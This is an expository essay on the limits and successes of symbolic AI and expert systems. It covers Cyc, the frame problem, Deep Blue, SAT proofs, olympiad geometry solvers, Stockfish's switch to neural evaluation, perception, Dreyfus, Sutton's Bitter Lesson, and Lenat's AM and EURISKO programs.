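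The trade-off between expressive language and tractable reasoning applies to neural networks and people as well as to symbolic AI. Levesque and Brachman stress that the difficulty comes from the questions themselves, so using English instead of logic would not remove it. They suggest that someone reading a geography book copes poorly with either-or facts and has to switch into a special puzzle-solving mode to reason about them. Human level therefore doesn't require complete reasoning, which makes the trade-off less damaging to symbolic AI than it may appear. But it does rule out the simplest plan for a scaled-up expert system, which is to write down everything true in a language as rich as English and have one general engine do all the reasoning.

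How much the worst case matters depends on the use. A mathematician with an open problem may happily let a theorem prover run for months, but a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it goes out can't wait that long. Its designers could make the engine answer "unknown" after a fixed time, but then they could no longer specify what the robot will conclude from what it knows. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected to the case for restricted languages. Lowd (2003), in *Doyle & Patil, "Two Theses of Knowledge Representation"*, summarises them as arguing that a system's usefulness depends on more than how long its worst query takes, and that different systems suit different needs. Cyc's designers also refused to restrict their language, and their experience is a good test of that position.

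### A car in Mill Street

Reasoning about change adds another difficulty. A rule about an action describes what the action changes, but logic alone does not determine from that rule whether everything else stayed the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

If Ann parks her car in Mill Street at nine and goes into a meeting, the engine can't infer from the rule about parking that the car is still there at noon, because the rule covers only the moment she parks. It would need more axioms stating that meetings, phone calls and rain don't move cars. With 1,000 kinds of action and 10,000 kinds of condition, there could be ten million of these axioms, nearly all stating that a particular action doesn't change a particular condition.

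A default rule replaces them: a thing stays where it is unless something is known to have moved it. The engine can now reason as follows.

1. The car was in Mill Street at nine, and the engine knows of nothing that moved it. It concludes that the car is there at noon.
2. A new fact arrives: the city cleared Mill Street at ten. By another default, the city tows any car it finds in a street it is clearing. The engine withdraws its conclusion and puts the car in the pound.
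3. A further fact arrives: Ann has a resident's permit, and the city leaves cars with permits alone. The engine withdraws the second conclusion and restores the first.

In ordinary logic, new facts can only add conclusions. Here a new fact removed one, and logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. It takes a lot of computation, because before applying a default the engine has to check that nothing in the knowledge base implies an exception. A full check requires showing that no exception follows, and a theorem prover may never halt when the statement it is trying to prove does not follow. In practice, an engine searches for exceptions for a while and then assumes there are none. A larger knowledge base gives it more to search, and withdrawing one conclusion may mean withdrawing others that depend on it, such as the plan to drive home at five.

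People seem to use defaults to save effort, yet Levesque and Brachman note that the best formal accounts available to them made reasoning with defaults harder than reasoning without them. Mistakes can also be difficult to notice. Boer and Sileno write that when pieces of knowledge interact in unforeseen ways, the designer is lucky if the failure is obvious, such as a violated constraint, because in many other cases the system just behaves unintelligently.

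### Cyc's thousand reasoners

Cyc's language goes beyond first-order logic. It allows statements about other statements, which Cyc's staff needed to describe what one government wants another to fear. Lenat and Marcus admit that the team made the mistake of looking for one fast reasoning method for the whole language, and say that such a method "probably doesn't exist". The team found two ways to work without one.

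One way to reason over a very large knowledge base is to divide it into contexts. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, covering periods, places, activities and people's beliefs. Each context has its own background assumptions, so axioms in the context for 2023 don't all have to begin with "in the year 2023", and the inference engine works faster on these shorter statements. Contexts also let Cyc store statements that would otherwise contradict each other. For example, it can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real world. But someone has to write rules for moving between contexts, because combining a fact from one with a rule from another may produce a conclusion that holds in neither.

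When defaults within a context conflict, Cyc generally uses the more specific argument. In a hypothetical from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria, Cyc infers that he probably speaks Basque.

The team's other answer was to store the same knowledge in several forms and write a specialised reasoner for each. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that pass along a chain, such as location. A theorem prover would need dozens of steps to conclude that Austin is in the Milky Way, but this reasoner works out all such pairs in advance and looks up the answer. Others are much narrower, such as one that solves quadratic equations and another that balances chemical equations. At each step, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress,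 until it solves the problem or reaches its time limit. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds.

Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat admits that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been true for decades. About ten years before the 2023 paper, the team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. This is striking evidence against relying on one general engine, because it comes from a strong supporter of explicit reasoning and covers decades of real use.

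The specialised reasoners work, but people have to write them. When Cyc is too slow for a new application, its staff show its chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid such a cumbersome route. The answer often becomes a new reasoner, sometimes with its own notation.

Cyc's reasoners have multiplied almost as fast as its knowledge base. Between 1989 and 2023, the number of reasoners grew about 55-fold, to 1,100, while the knowledge base grew roughly 60-fold, from half a million entries to around 30 million. If the two continued to grow together, a billion axioms would need more than 35,000 reasoners. That projection is crude, because it rests on two points and the early entries were not of the same kind as the later axioms. The need for new reasoners might also eventually decline, since the most general ones serve every field. These two totals show no sign of that, though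 a count of reasoners per new application would be a much better test. Lenat and Marcus concede that even with all 1,100 reasoners, Cyc is often not fast enough, and is certainly slower than a chatbot.

### Where explicit search passed people

The optimist's best evidence comes from narrower tasks, where explicit rules and a great deal of search have beaten very capable people.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at about two. A chess position typically offers around 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each side means nearly two billion lines. Deep Blue reduced this number by alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. An evaluation function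 scored the position at the end of each line. Slides from the Hot Chips conference about the machine's chips list the aim of including every evaluation term in the chess books, as well as terms for the known weaknesses of computers. Deep Blue therefore depended on both hand-written knowledge and speed.

In October 1996, William McCune's theorem prover EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. The conjecture was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The search took about eight days, and the proof was short enough for people to check. EQP was a general prover for equations, much closer to the component that Cyc's team turned off than to a specialised reasoner. A general prover was practical here because mathematicians needed only one answer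 and could wait a week for it.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the whole numbers can't be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling the question. The proof needs only the numbers up to 7,825, which can be divided in 2^7825 ways, a figure with more than 2,300 digits.

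Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each number has a variable that records which group it is in, and each triple adds two conditions, which require at least one of its members to be in the first group and at least one in the second. One search method splits the problem into many smaller cases. Another works through each case and turns every dead end into a new condition so that the search doesn't repeat it. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. A computer can check the proof, though it is too long for a person to read, and they released a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it.

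SAT belongs to the simple language without "every" and "some", where the worst cases still appear too hard to solve in practice. This success is therefore a good argument against dismissing explicit reasoning because of the trade-off. Many important problems are much easier than the worst case, and engineers can discover this only by trying to solve them.

### Olympiad geometry

Geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allow a direct comparison between explicit and neural methods. Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns a problem's hypotheses and conclusion into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. In January 2024, AlphaGeometry's developers reported that the method solved ten of thirty olympiad problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues retested it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic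 AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and found that it solved fifteen. On a laptop, it solved fourteen of these within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. Combining it with an older engine that applies geometric rules step by step raised the total to 21.

Many of these proofs need a point that is not in the original diagram, and there are endless candidates. AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest points. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAGeo, a program that uses no neural network to solve the problems. It calculates where everything in the diagram lies and tries points with special properties, such as one where three lines happen to meet. It also has a faster rule engine. The table compares the results with contestants' average scores.

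| Solver | Neural network at run time | Problems solved (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| Average contestant | – | 15.2 |
| Average bronze medallist | – | 19.3 |
| Wu's method with geometric rules | No | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | – | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 (25 announced, one proof wrong) |
| Geometric rules with random extra points | No | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | – | 25.9 |
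| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

A fast rule engine that chose extra points at random did about as well as AlphaGeometry, even though choosing those points was the part of the job that had seemed to need a neural network. Researchers had evidently underestimated explicit methods, and they may be doing so elsewhere.

But the thirty problems had been public for nearly two years, so Duan and colleagues could design their heuristics with them in mind. The researchers also rate most of the problems as relatively easy, and the set leaves out olympiad problems that can't be stated in its formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the hybrid AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all the contest's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solved 54%.

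Translating problems from English also remained difficult. When Duan and colleagues built a larger set of problems, they used the language model GPT-4o to translate them into formal language. Fewer than 20% of the problems were translated into a form that passed a numerical check, and people had to revise the rest by hand.

### Why these tasks suit explicit search

Chess, the Robbins conjecture, the Pythagorean triples problem and olympiad geometry all have exact rules and complete information. A chess player sees the whole board, and everything relevant to a theorem follows from its axioms, so no new fact can turn up later and overturn a conclusion. The answers can also be checked, which lets programmers use unreliable shortcuts in the search, since a bad guess in geometry wastes time but can't make a false proof valid.

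Some other valuable work is similar, including verifying computer chips and parts of scheduling, but most professional work is not. Doctors work with incomplete information and rules that have exceptions, and even the specialists who judged MYCIN disagreed about the right treatment. The successes of explicit search are strong evidence that it can outperform people once someone has stated a problem exactly, but only weak evidence about tasks where most of the work is stating the problem.

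### What happened to Stockfish

Even in chess, the hand-written knowledge did not last. Stockfish, long one of the strongest chess programs, used alpha-beta search with an evaluation function that experts wrote and then tuned over huge numbers of test games. On 6 August 2020, its developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that in their test of 60,000 games, the network version used the same kind of search and took 63% of the available points against the hand-written version. This was a gain of 92.8 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength.

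Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out on 2 September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated gain of 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, which includes the effect of tuning the rest of the program. In short games, the Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the gain at 168 points, compared with 29 and 46 for the previous two releases.

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five releases, hoping it would provide ideas for the network or the search, but it never did. By the end, Stockfish used it only for positions that one side had nearly won, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They removed it in July 2023, calling it "probably the best of its class" in a note that *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reproduces. It made up about a quarter of the code, and removing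 it lowered the program's rating by roughly 2 Elo points. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the program's documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* quotes. With a gap that size, the stronger player wins about four-fifths of the available game points.

The network won despite roughly halving the number of positions the program could examine each second, so it must have evaluated each position much better. Explicit search helped make this possible, because the developers trained the network on scores for millions of positions that a program had searched to moderate depth. Boer and Sileno generalize that once programmers can handle a game by explicit search, they can generate reliable training examples whenever they need them.

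Developers have kept the search and are still improving it. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, had a heavily refined search and a new network, and gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 19 followed in September with up to 44 more. The program is now a hybrid, which Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes as a neural network paired with a symbolic tree of moves.

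Stockfish 11 had no neural network and already played far better than any person, so its hand-written evaluation was good enough to pass human level in chess. The later decision to abandon that evaluation is poor evidence that written rules can't pass human level. It is better evidence about what developers will choose. Stockfish's developers had spent years refining the rules, in a field with exact scores and millions of test games, and they gave up the rules within three years of adopting a learned alternative.

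## Perception, language and exceptions

A chess program receives its position as exact symbols. Most tasks start with light, sound or ordinary sentences, which have to be turned into symbols before an inference engine can use them. Doctors did this for MYCIN, but a system at human level would have to do it without human help.

### Counting palm trees

A program that counts the palm trees in a photograph receives the image as a grid of numbers. A common format has 3,840 columns and 2,160 rows of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes about 25 million numbers. Nothing in the grid marks where a tree begins or ends.

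Programmers have worked for years on an easy version of this task, because plantation owners want to know how many oil palms they have. From above, oil palms look like roundish green crowns, usually in rows. *Semi-automatic detection and counting of oil palm trees* lists six steps for counting them in images taken from aircraft. Every step relies on an assumption about how palms look, and pictures in which the assumption fails are easy to think of.

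1. Spectral analysis keeps the pixels whose colours match oil palms. Evening light shifts the colour of every leaf, and other plants may have the same colour anyway.
2. Texture analysis looks for the way brightness varies across fronds. That pattern changes with the height of the camera.
3. Edge enhancement sharpens the places where neighbouring numbers differ a lot. A shadow can have as sharp an edge as a crown.
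4. Segmentation divides the picture into regions. Two touching crowns may come out as one region, and a shadow across a crown may split it in two.
5. Morphological analysis tidies the regions by filling holes and cutting thin links. Settings that separate large crowns can erase young palms.
6. Blob analysis counts the regions that remain, including all the earlier mistakes.

A programmer can repair any one of these faults, but each repair introduces new conditions that the program must handle. Another common method slides a sample image of a palm, called a template, across the picture and looks for close matches. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Tree Detection Methods* (2023), the results depend directly on the templates people build, and the traditional method relies heavily on shades of grey. One improved version therefore matches the tree and its shadow separately and combines the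 results. This should help on sunny days, but a programmer must then decide what the program does when it is cloudy.

Template matching on one set of drone photographs reported 1,162 palms, of which 1,146 were real. The photographs contained 1,892 palms, so the program missed 39% of them. Khalid's *Semi-automatic oil palm tree counting from pleiades satellite imagery and airborne LiDAR* used laser measurements of height as well as satellite images, but its best method was only 38.9% accurate.

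Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning Based Oil Palm Tree Detection and Counting*, used a neural network to detect and count palms on crowded Malaysian plantations. They labelled 9,000 small squares of a satellite image, 5,000 with a palm at the centre and 4,000 without, and trained the network on 7,200 of them. The network then classified squares across the whole image, moving three pixels at a time. They measured accuracy as the average of two figures, the share of reported trees that were real and the share of real trees that the network found. It was 96%, 96% and 99% in the three test areas.

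Two traditional methods did worse on the same images. One looked for the point in each crown with the strongest signal and missed young palms, whose strongest signal isn't at the top of the tree. The other, template matching, failed where crowns overlapped. Li and colleagues tuned their own network carefully and may have spent less effort on the other two methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also kept a hand-written rule that merged detections too close together to be separate palms, because the network often detected the same tree several times.

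Plantations are a favourable case. *Detection and Geographic Localization of Natural Objects in the Wild* (2025) notes that most studies cover commercial species and few cover palms growing wild in tropical forest. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in any kind of photograph. The model reached 74% of estimated human performance on the paper's own test, which has a very large vocabulary, and 93.8% accuracy on CountBench, a set of counting questions.

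*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models that answer questions about pictures in words recognise objects very well but often miscount when there are five or more. Recognising objects was the part programmers could not code, whereas adding one to a total for each object takes a single line.

Still, an explicit procedure for counting palm trees exists. A trained network is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, which a programmer could type out as ordinary code. But the first two layers of the small network that Li and colleagues used contain about 43,500 adjustable numbers, and nobody could have worked out their values from what people know about palms. The procedure is also a poor example of what expert-system builders meant by a rule, because no single number in it represents a fact about palms.

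### "People love their children"

Everyday knowledge causes similar trouble even when it is already in words. Scientific American gives three examples of statements Cyc's staff wrote: daughters are children, people love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. An inference engine can conclude from these that Anna will smile when she sees her daughter.

That is a good guess if Anna is meeting her daughter at the airport, but a bad one if the daughter is unconscious in hospital, is testifying against Anna in court, or was separated from Anna as a baby and is now a stranger on a train. An engineer can add an exception for children in danger, but a mother may well smile at a sick child to reassure her, so that exception needs its own exception. "Danger" also has no sharp boundary, since a child on a bicycle is in some danger.

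The default rules for Ann's car in Mill Street would let the engine withdraw its conclusion once an exception was known to apply. Someone still has to write the exceptions, and there must be a way to determine whether one applies to a given case.

Errors also accumulate along a chain of such rules. If each default holds in 95% of cases and the exceptions are independent, a conclusion that needs ten of them is right about 60% of the time. At 99% each, a 100-step argument is right only 37% of the time. These figures don't describe Cyc's actual error rate, because many of the steps in its long arguments are exact, such as those about which place lies inside which. But this accumulation of errors is why long chains work far better for geography than for family life. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that general rules make reasoning more efficient but lose accuracy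 on subjects with many exceptions, and that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

A system doesn't need a complete list of exceptions to match people, who often misjudge each other's families. Learned systems also make mistakes about unusual families. The example therefore doesn't prove that rules can't do the task. The rules are hard to write because the people writing them can't list most of the exceptions in advance, though they would recognise them immediately.

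### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built a general argument on this gap between recognising and stating. He set it out first in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 RAND Corporation paper, and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus separated "knowing-that", the slow, step-by-step reasoning people use when they get stuck on a problem, from "knowing-how", the skill with which they recognise a face or find the right thing to say. He held that expertise is mostly knowing-how, which rests on a background sense of what matters in a situation. People acquire this sense through their bodies, goals and culture, he argued, and don't store it as separate facts.

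*Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, applies this to expert systems. A learner driver may change gear at a fixed speed because the instructor said so. An experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, without thinking about it. If a knowledge engineer asks for the rule, the experienced driver will probably repeat the one from the driving lessons. The engineer then writes a beginner's rule into the program, mistaking it for expert knowledge.

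John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, answered part of this objection by arguing that a machine might represent what people know in symbols even if people don't think in rules. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to whether all knowledge can be formalized, which Dreyfus saw no reason to believe.

MYCIN is evidence against the strongest version of Dreyfus's view, because specialists stated rules that let the program perform as well as specialists. But it relied on doctors to examine the patients first, which takes much of a doctor's know-how. Chess is a different kind of counterexample. Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s and then lost to one, Mac Hack. A later program used explicit search to beat the world champion without imitating a grandmaster's intuition, so a program can sometimes do without know-how if it has another way to reach the answer.

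Neural networks support half of Dreyfus's argument. They acquire skills that no expert could have dictated, as he would have predicted. Yet they run on digital computers by exact arithmetic, so know-how does have a formal description, though not one that people can produce by reflecting on what they do. In 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over." He had won against knowledge engineering, but he had not shown that no set of rules could produce these skills.

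### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Brooks describes a good example in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the robot cart that Moravec had running outdoors at Stanford by 1979. It took about 15 minutes to move one metre, and shadows confused it because they moved in the meantime. MYCIN's evaluators, also at Stanford, published the meningitis test in 1979.

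Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at perception and movement, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are rather bad at it. People find seeing easy because the brain does the work without their noticing, so someone who tries to write rules for seeing can report almost nothing about how it is done. This is again a limit on the people who write the rules. Moravec also thought that perception needed far more computing power than machines then had, which would have held back any method.

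The observation applies less strongly to vision now that learned systems are good at it, but it still holds elsewhere. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives, which AI systems don't, while hardly any animal can do the mathematics that AI systems can. His guest, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, replied by naming the paradox.

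### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Symbols in a knowledge base get their meaning from their relations to other symbols, and the problem is how any of them connect to the world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent years on hand-coded vision systems, compares this to having a Korean dictionary with all its definitions in Korean. A human reader might eventually guess some of the words because the dictionary describes a familiar world, but a visitor from another planet would not have that help. In ordinary use, people connect the symbols to the world. For example, someone using a search engine chooses the words to type and then decides which results are relevant to the question.

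Unlike the arguments from know-how and from evolution, this one identifies a limit on one kind of rule. Rules that link symbols only to other symbols can't determine which pixels are a palm tree, no matter how many rules there are. A system with a camera and rules that lead from pixels to symbols doesn't have this limit, but the hard part is then writing those rules, which is the palm-tree problem again.

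Linking words to images is not enough for understanding either. In 2014 a Google network captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". Brooks pointed out that the same network could not have determined whether a person can eat a Frisbee. In 2018 he thought that combining perception with general knowledge was still a long way off. Models that take both pictures and text now routinely answer questions like his, and they learned both perception and general knowledge from data.

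### Speech, translation and pictures

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers. The system was to have a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Two systems from Carnegie Mellon University did best. Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, and each module posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard" where other modules could revise them. It interpreted about 90% of its test sentences correctly. Harpy, which interpreted 95% correctly, compiled its grammar and pronunciations into one large network of possible sound sequences and searched for the path that best fitted the recording.

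People had written much of Harpy's knowledge too, so its lead is better evidence for search than for learning. Learning took over in stages. By the end of the 1980s the leading systems used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. Engineers still hand-built the detectors that picked out clues in the raw signal until, as Brooks describes, deep networks learned those too. In 2026 learned systems do nearly all speech recognition, from dictation to household devices.

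Machine translation began with rules. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program with 250 words and six grammar rules that translated selected Russian sentences. The company Systran spent decades extending this approach with large dictionaries and grammars. Around 1990 IBM researchers began to estimate translations statistically from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared translation systems in 2005, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 for Arabic into English and Systran's rule-based system scored 0.11. The scores use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations.

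The true gap was probably smaller. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU greatly underrated a Systran system compared with human judges. But Google, which had used Systran's software for most languages, replaced it with its own statistical system by the end of 2007, then began replacing that with neural networks in 2016. In 2026 neural networks are the standard translators, including general-purpose language models not built specifically for translation.

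Computer vision started with a famously optimistic plan, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), to have MIT's summer workers build a significant part of a visual system. By the end of July the program was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects like cigarette packs, and then to tools and cups. The memo proposes a list of pattern-action rules, much like those of later expert systems. A pattern would describe a cylinder by the lines and curves around its faces, and the action would update the program's description of the scene.

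For years afterwards, researchers adapted the world to suit such programs. The robot Shakey, at SRI, worked in a carefully lit room of large blocks with a different matt colour on each side. Later vision researchers gave up most of the rules but still designed the features a program measured, and trained only the final step that assigned a label. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories of object, a neural network that learned its own features failed to include the right answer in its five guesses for 15.3% of the images. The best entry with hand-designed features failed on 26.2%. Learned systems now name the objects in ordinary photographs so well that *CountVideoBench* (2026) tests whether they can count objects in video.

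### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from such histories in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward.

1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so much more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical research project.
2. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
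3. In the long run the built-in knowledge stops helping and even gets in the way, because it complicates the methods and takes up researchers' time.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, the two methods that go on improving as computing grows.
5. What minds contain is endlessly complex, so there is no prospect of writing it all in.
6. Researchers should therefore build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

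This is an argument against hand-written knowledge rather than against symbols. Scientific American retells the chess example as a victory for programs that learned from game data, but Sutton credits the 1997 win to massive search and gives learning only a small part. Deep Blue also had plenty of human chess knowledge, so it supports the fourth step better than the third. Stockfish's later move to a learned evaluation supports the third step much more clearly. Sutton's other examples are Go, speech and vision. Success is easy to judge in all four fields, which learning requires, so the lesson may hold less well for work that is hard to score than these examples suggest.

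A week after Sutton's essay, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved to designing networks and to collecting and labeling their training images. The networks that dominated image recognition have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, which would take vastly more computation to learn from scratch. Networks perform worse where people leave knowledge out. For example, one trained for driving mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, since stop signs are red. Brooks added that chips were improving more slowly and that training consumed too much power. He concluded that a fair comparison of methods should count everything they require, including human work, computation and power.

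He was right about the labour. Carion and colleagues used a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts, based on the public database Wikidata, to choose what their model should learn, and people checked the first 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. But labelling an image differs from writing a rule because someone who labels a square "palm" only has to recognise a palm, not explain how they did it. Learned systems get past Feigenbaum's bottleneck because experts can give examples of know-how that they can't state. People can also do a smaller share of the work. Carion and colleagues trained other models to do much of the checking, which roughly doubled the output. In a test on pictures of food and drink, data that no person had labelled eventually worked about as well as human-labelled data.

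Kaelbling takes a position between the two and uses whatever makes her robots better. Her former student Jiayuan Mao described to Scientific American a task of answering questions about simple scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao said that a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. If the network only identifies the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations between them, 10% of those examples are enough, and 1% still gives 92%. That is a large reduction, though in a setting where "behind" and "green" have clear meanings. It supports the hybrid approach but offers little support for the hand-written one, because a trained network still identifies the objects.

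Sutton hasn't moved towards her position. In 2025 he told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He told Patel that search and learning had "totally won" against methods built on human knowledge. He was less sure that language models are an example of his lesson. They use huge amounts of computing but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also called the lesson an observation about one seventy-year period that needn't hold for the next seventy years. His third step depends partly on researchers' time being scarce, so it would need new support if that changed.

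A further objection is that learning needs data, and some fields have very little. A neural network might learn to predict the planets from 10,000 observed positions, but Newton's laws do it better from a handful. They determine a planet's whole path from its position and velocity at one moment. Position and velocity together are six numbers, and each sighting gives two angles, so three good sightings are enough. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi followed the newly discovered Ceres for about six weeks before losing it in the Sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit from three of the sightings, and astronomers found it again at the end of the year, close to where he had predicted.

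The objection is sound and limits Sutton's advice to leave discoveries out, but it lends much less support to expert systems. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, though finding it took many years of astronomical observations. Nobody has found a comparably short law for what a palm tree looks like or when a mother will smile. Explicit laws have a clear advantage in fields like mechanics, which already have exact ones. A robot plumber would also have little data about the particular old sink it was repairing, but no short law describes such sinks well enough to make up for that.

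## Rules written by machines

Expert systems are hard to scale up partly because the people who write them work slowly and can't put much of what they know into words. A program that wrote its own rules might avoid both problems, and Douglas Lenat tried to build one before he turned to Cyc. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he proposed having the program learn by discovery as one long-range solution to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

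### AM

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (1976), explored elementary mathematics. It began with set-theory concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try next and which results to keep. Under one heuristic, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) describes how AM found that some factorisations of numbers are pairs, defined those pairs as a concept, and from there arrived at the prime numbers. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its usual inputs. AM applied this heuristic to addition, adding only primes, and found that the results were the even numbers. This led it to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

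AM stored each concept as a short test written in the programming language Lisp. The test for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, concluded that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs. Because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. He wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

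As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them seldom produced anything useful. Length matters because there are far more possible long definitions than short ones. A language with 50 basic terms has about six million sequences of four terms, which a computer can easily try one by one, but more than 10^20 sequences of twelve. A program that varies definitions without knowing much about the subject will therefore mostly find ideas that its language can express very briefly.

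### EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It treated each heuristic as a concept, so heuristics could modify one another. The early results were terrible. A heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each of which could be more than a page of Lisp, and an arbitrary change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into many small labelled slots, such as one for whatever the heuristic prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and many more of the modified heuristics were useful.

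Lenat gives an example of how EURISKO learned from a mistake. It had often used the heuristic H12 successfully, and it had another heuristic for generalising anything that works often, so it changed an AND in H12's conditions to OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each a limited chance of taking effect, and recorded how well they worked. One rule it kept was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

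### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO is best known for winning a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game set in the *Traveller* universe. Players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Tactics matter little, so the better design usually wins. Each ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ships, so trying every design is impossible.

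1. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, to describe the weapons, the damage and the other rules of the game. He also supplied a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships.
2. EURISKO changed the design and simulated battles between fleets. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules, any of which would explain the result. It checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it ran new battles between fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
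4. The rules that passed guided the next changes to the fleet.

EURISKO simulated some 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. One of its findings was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. By the fifth exchange, the enemy had no ships left.

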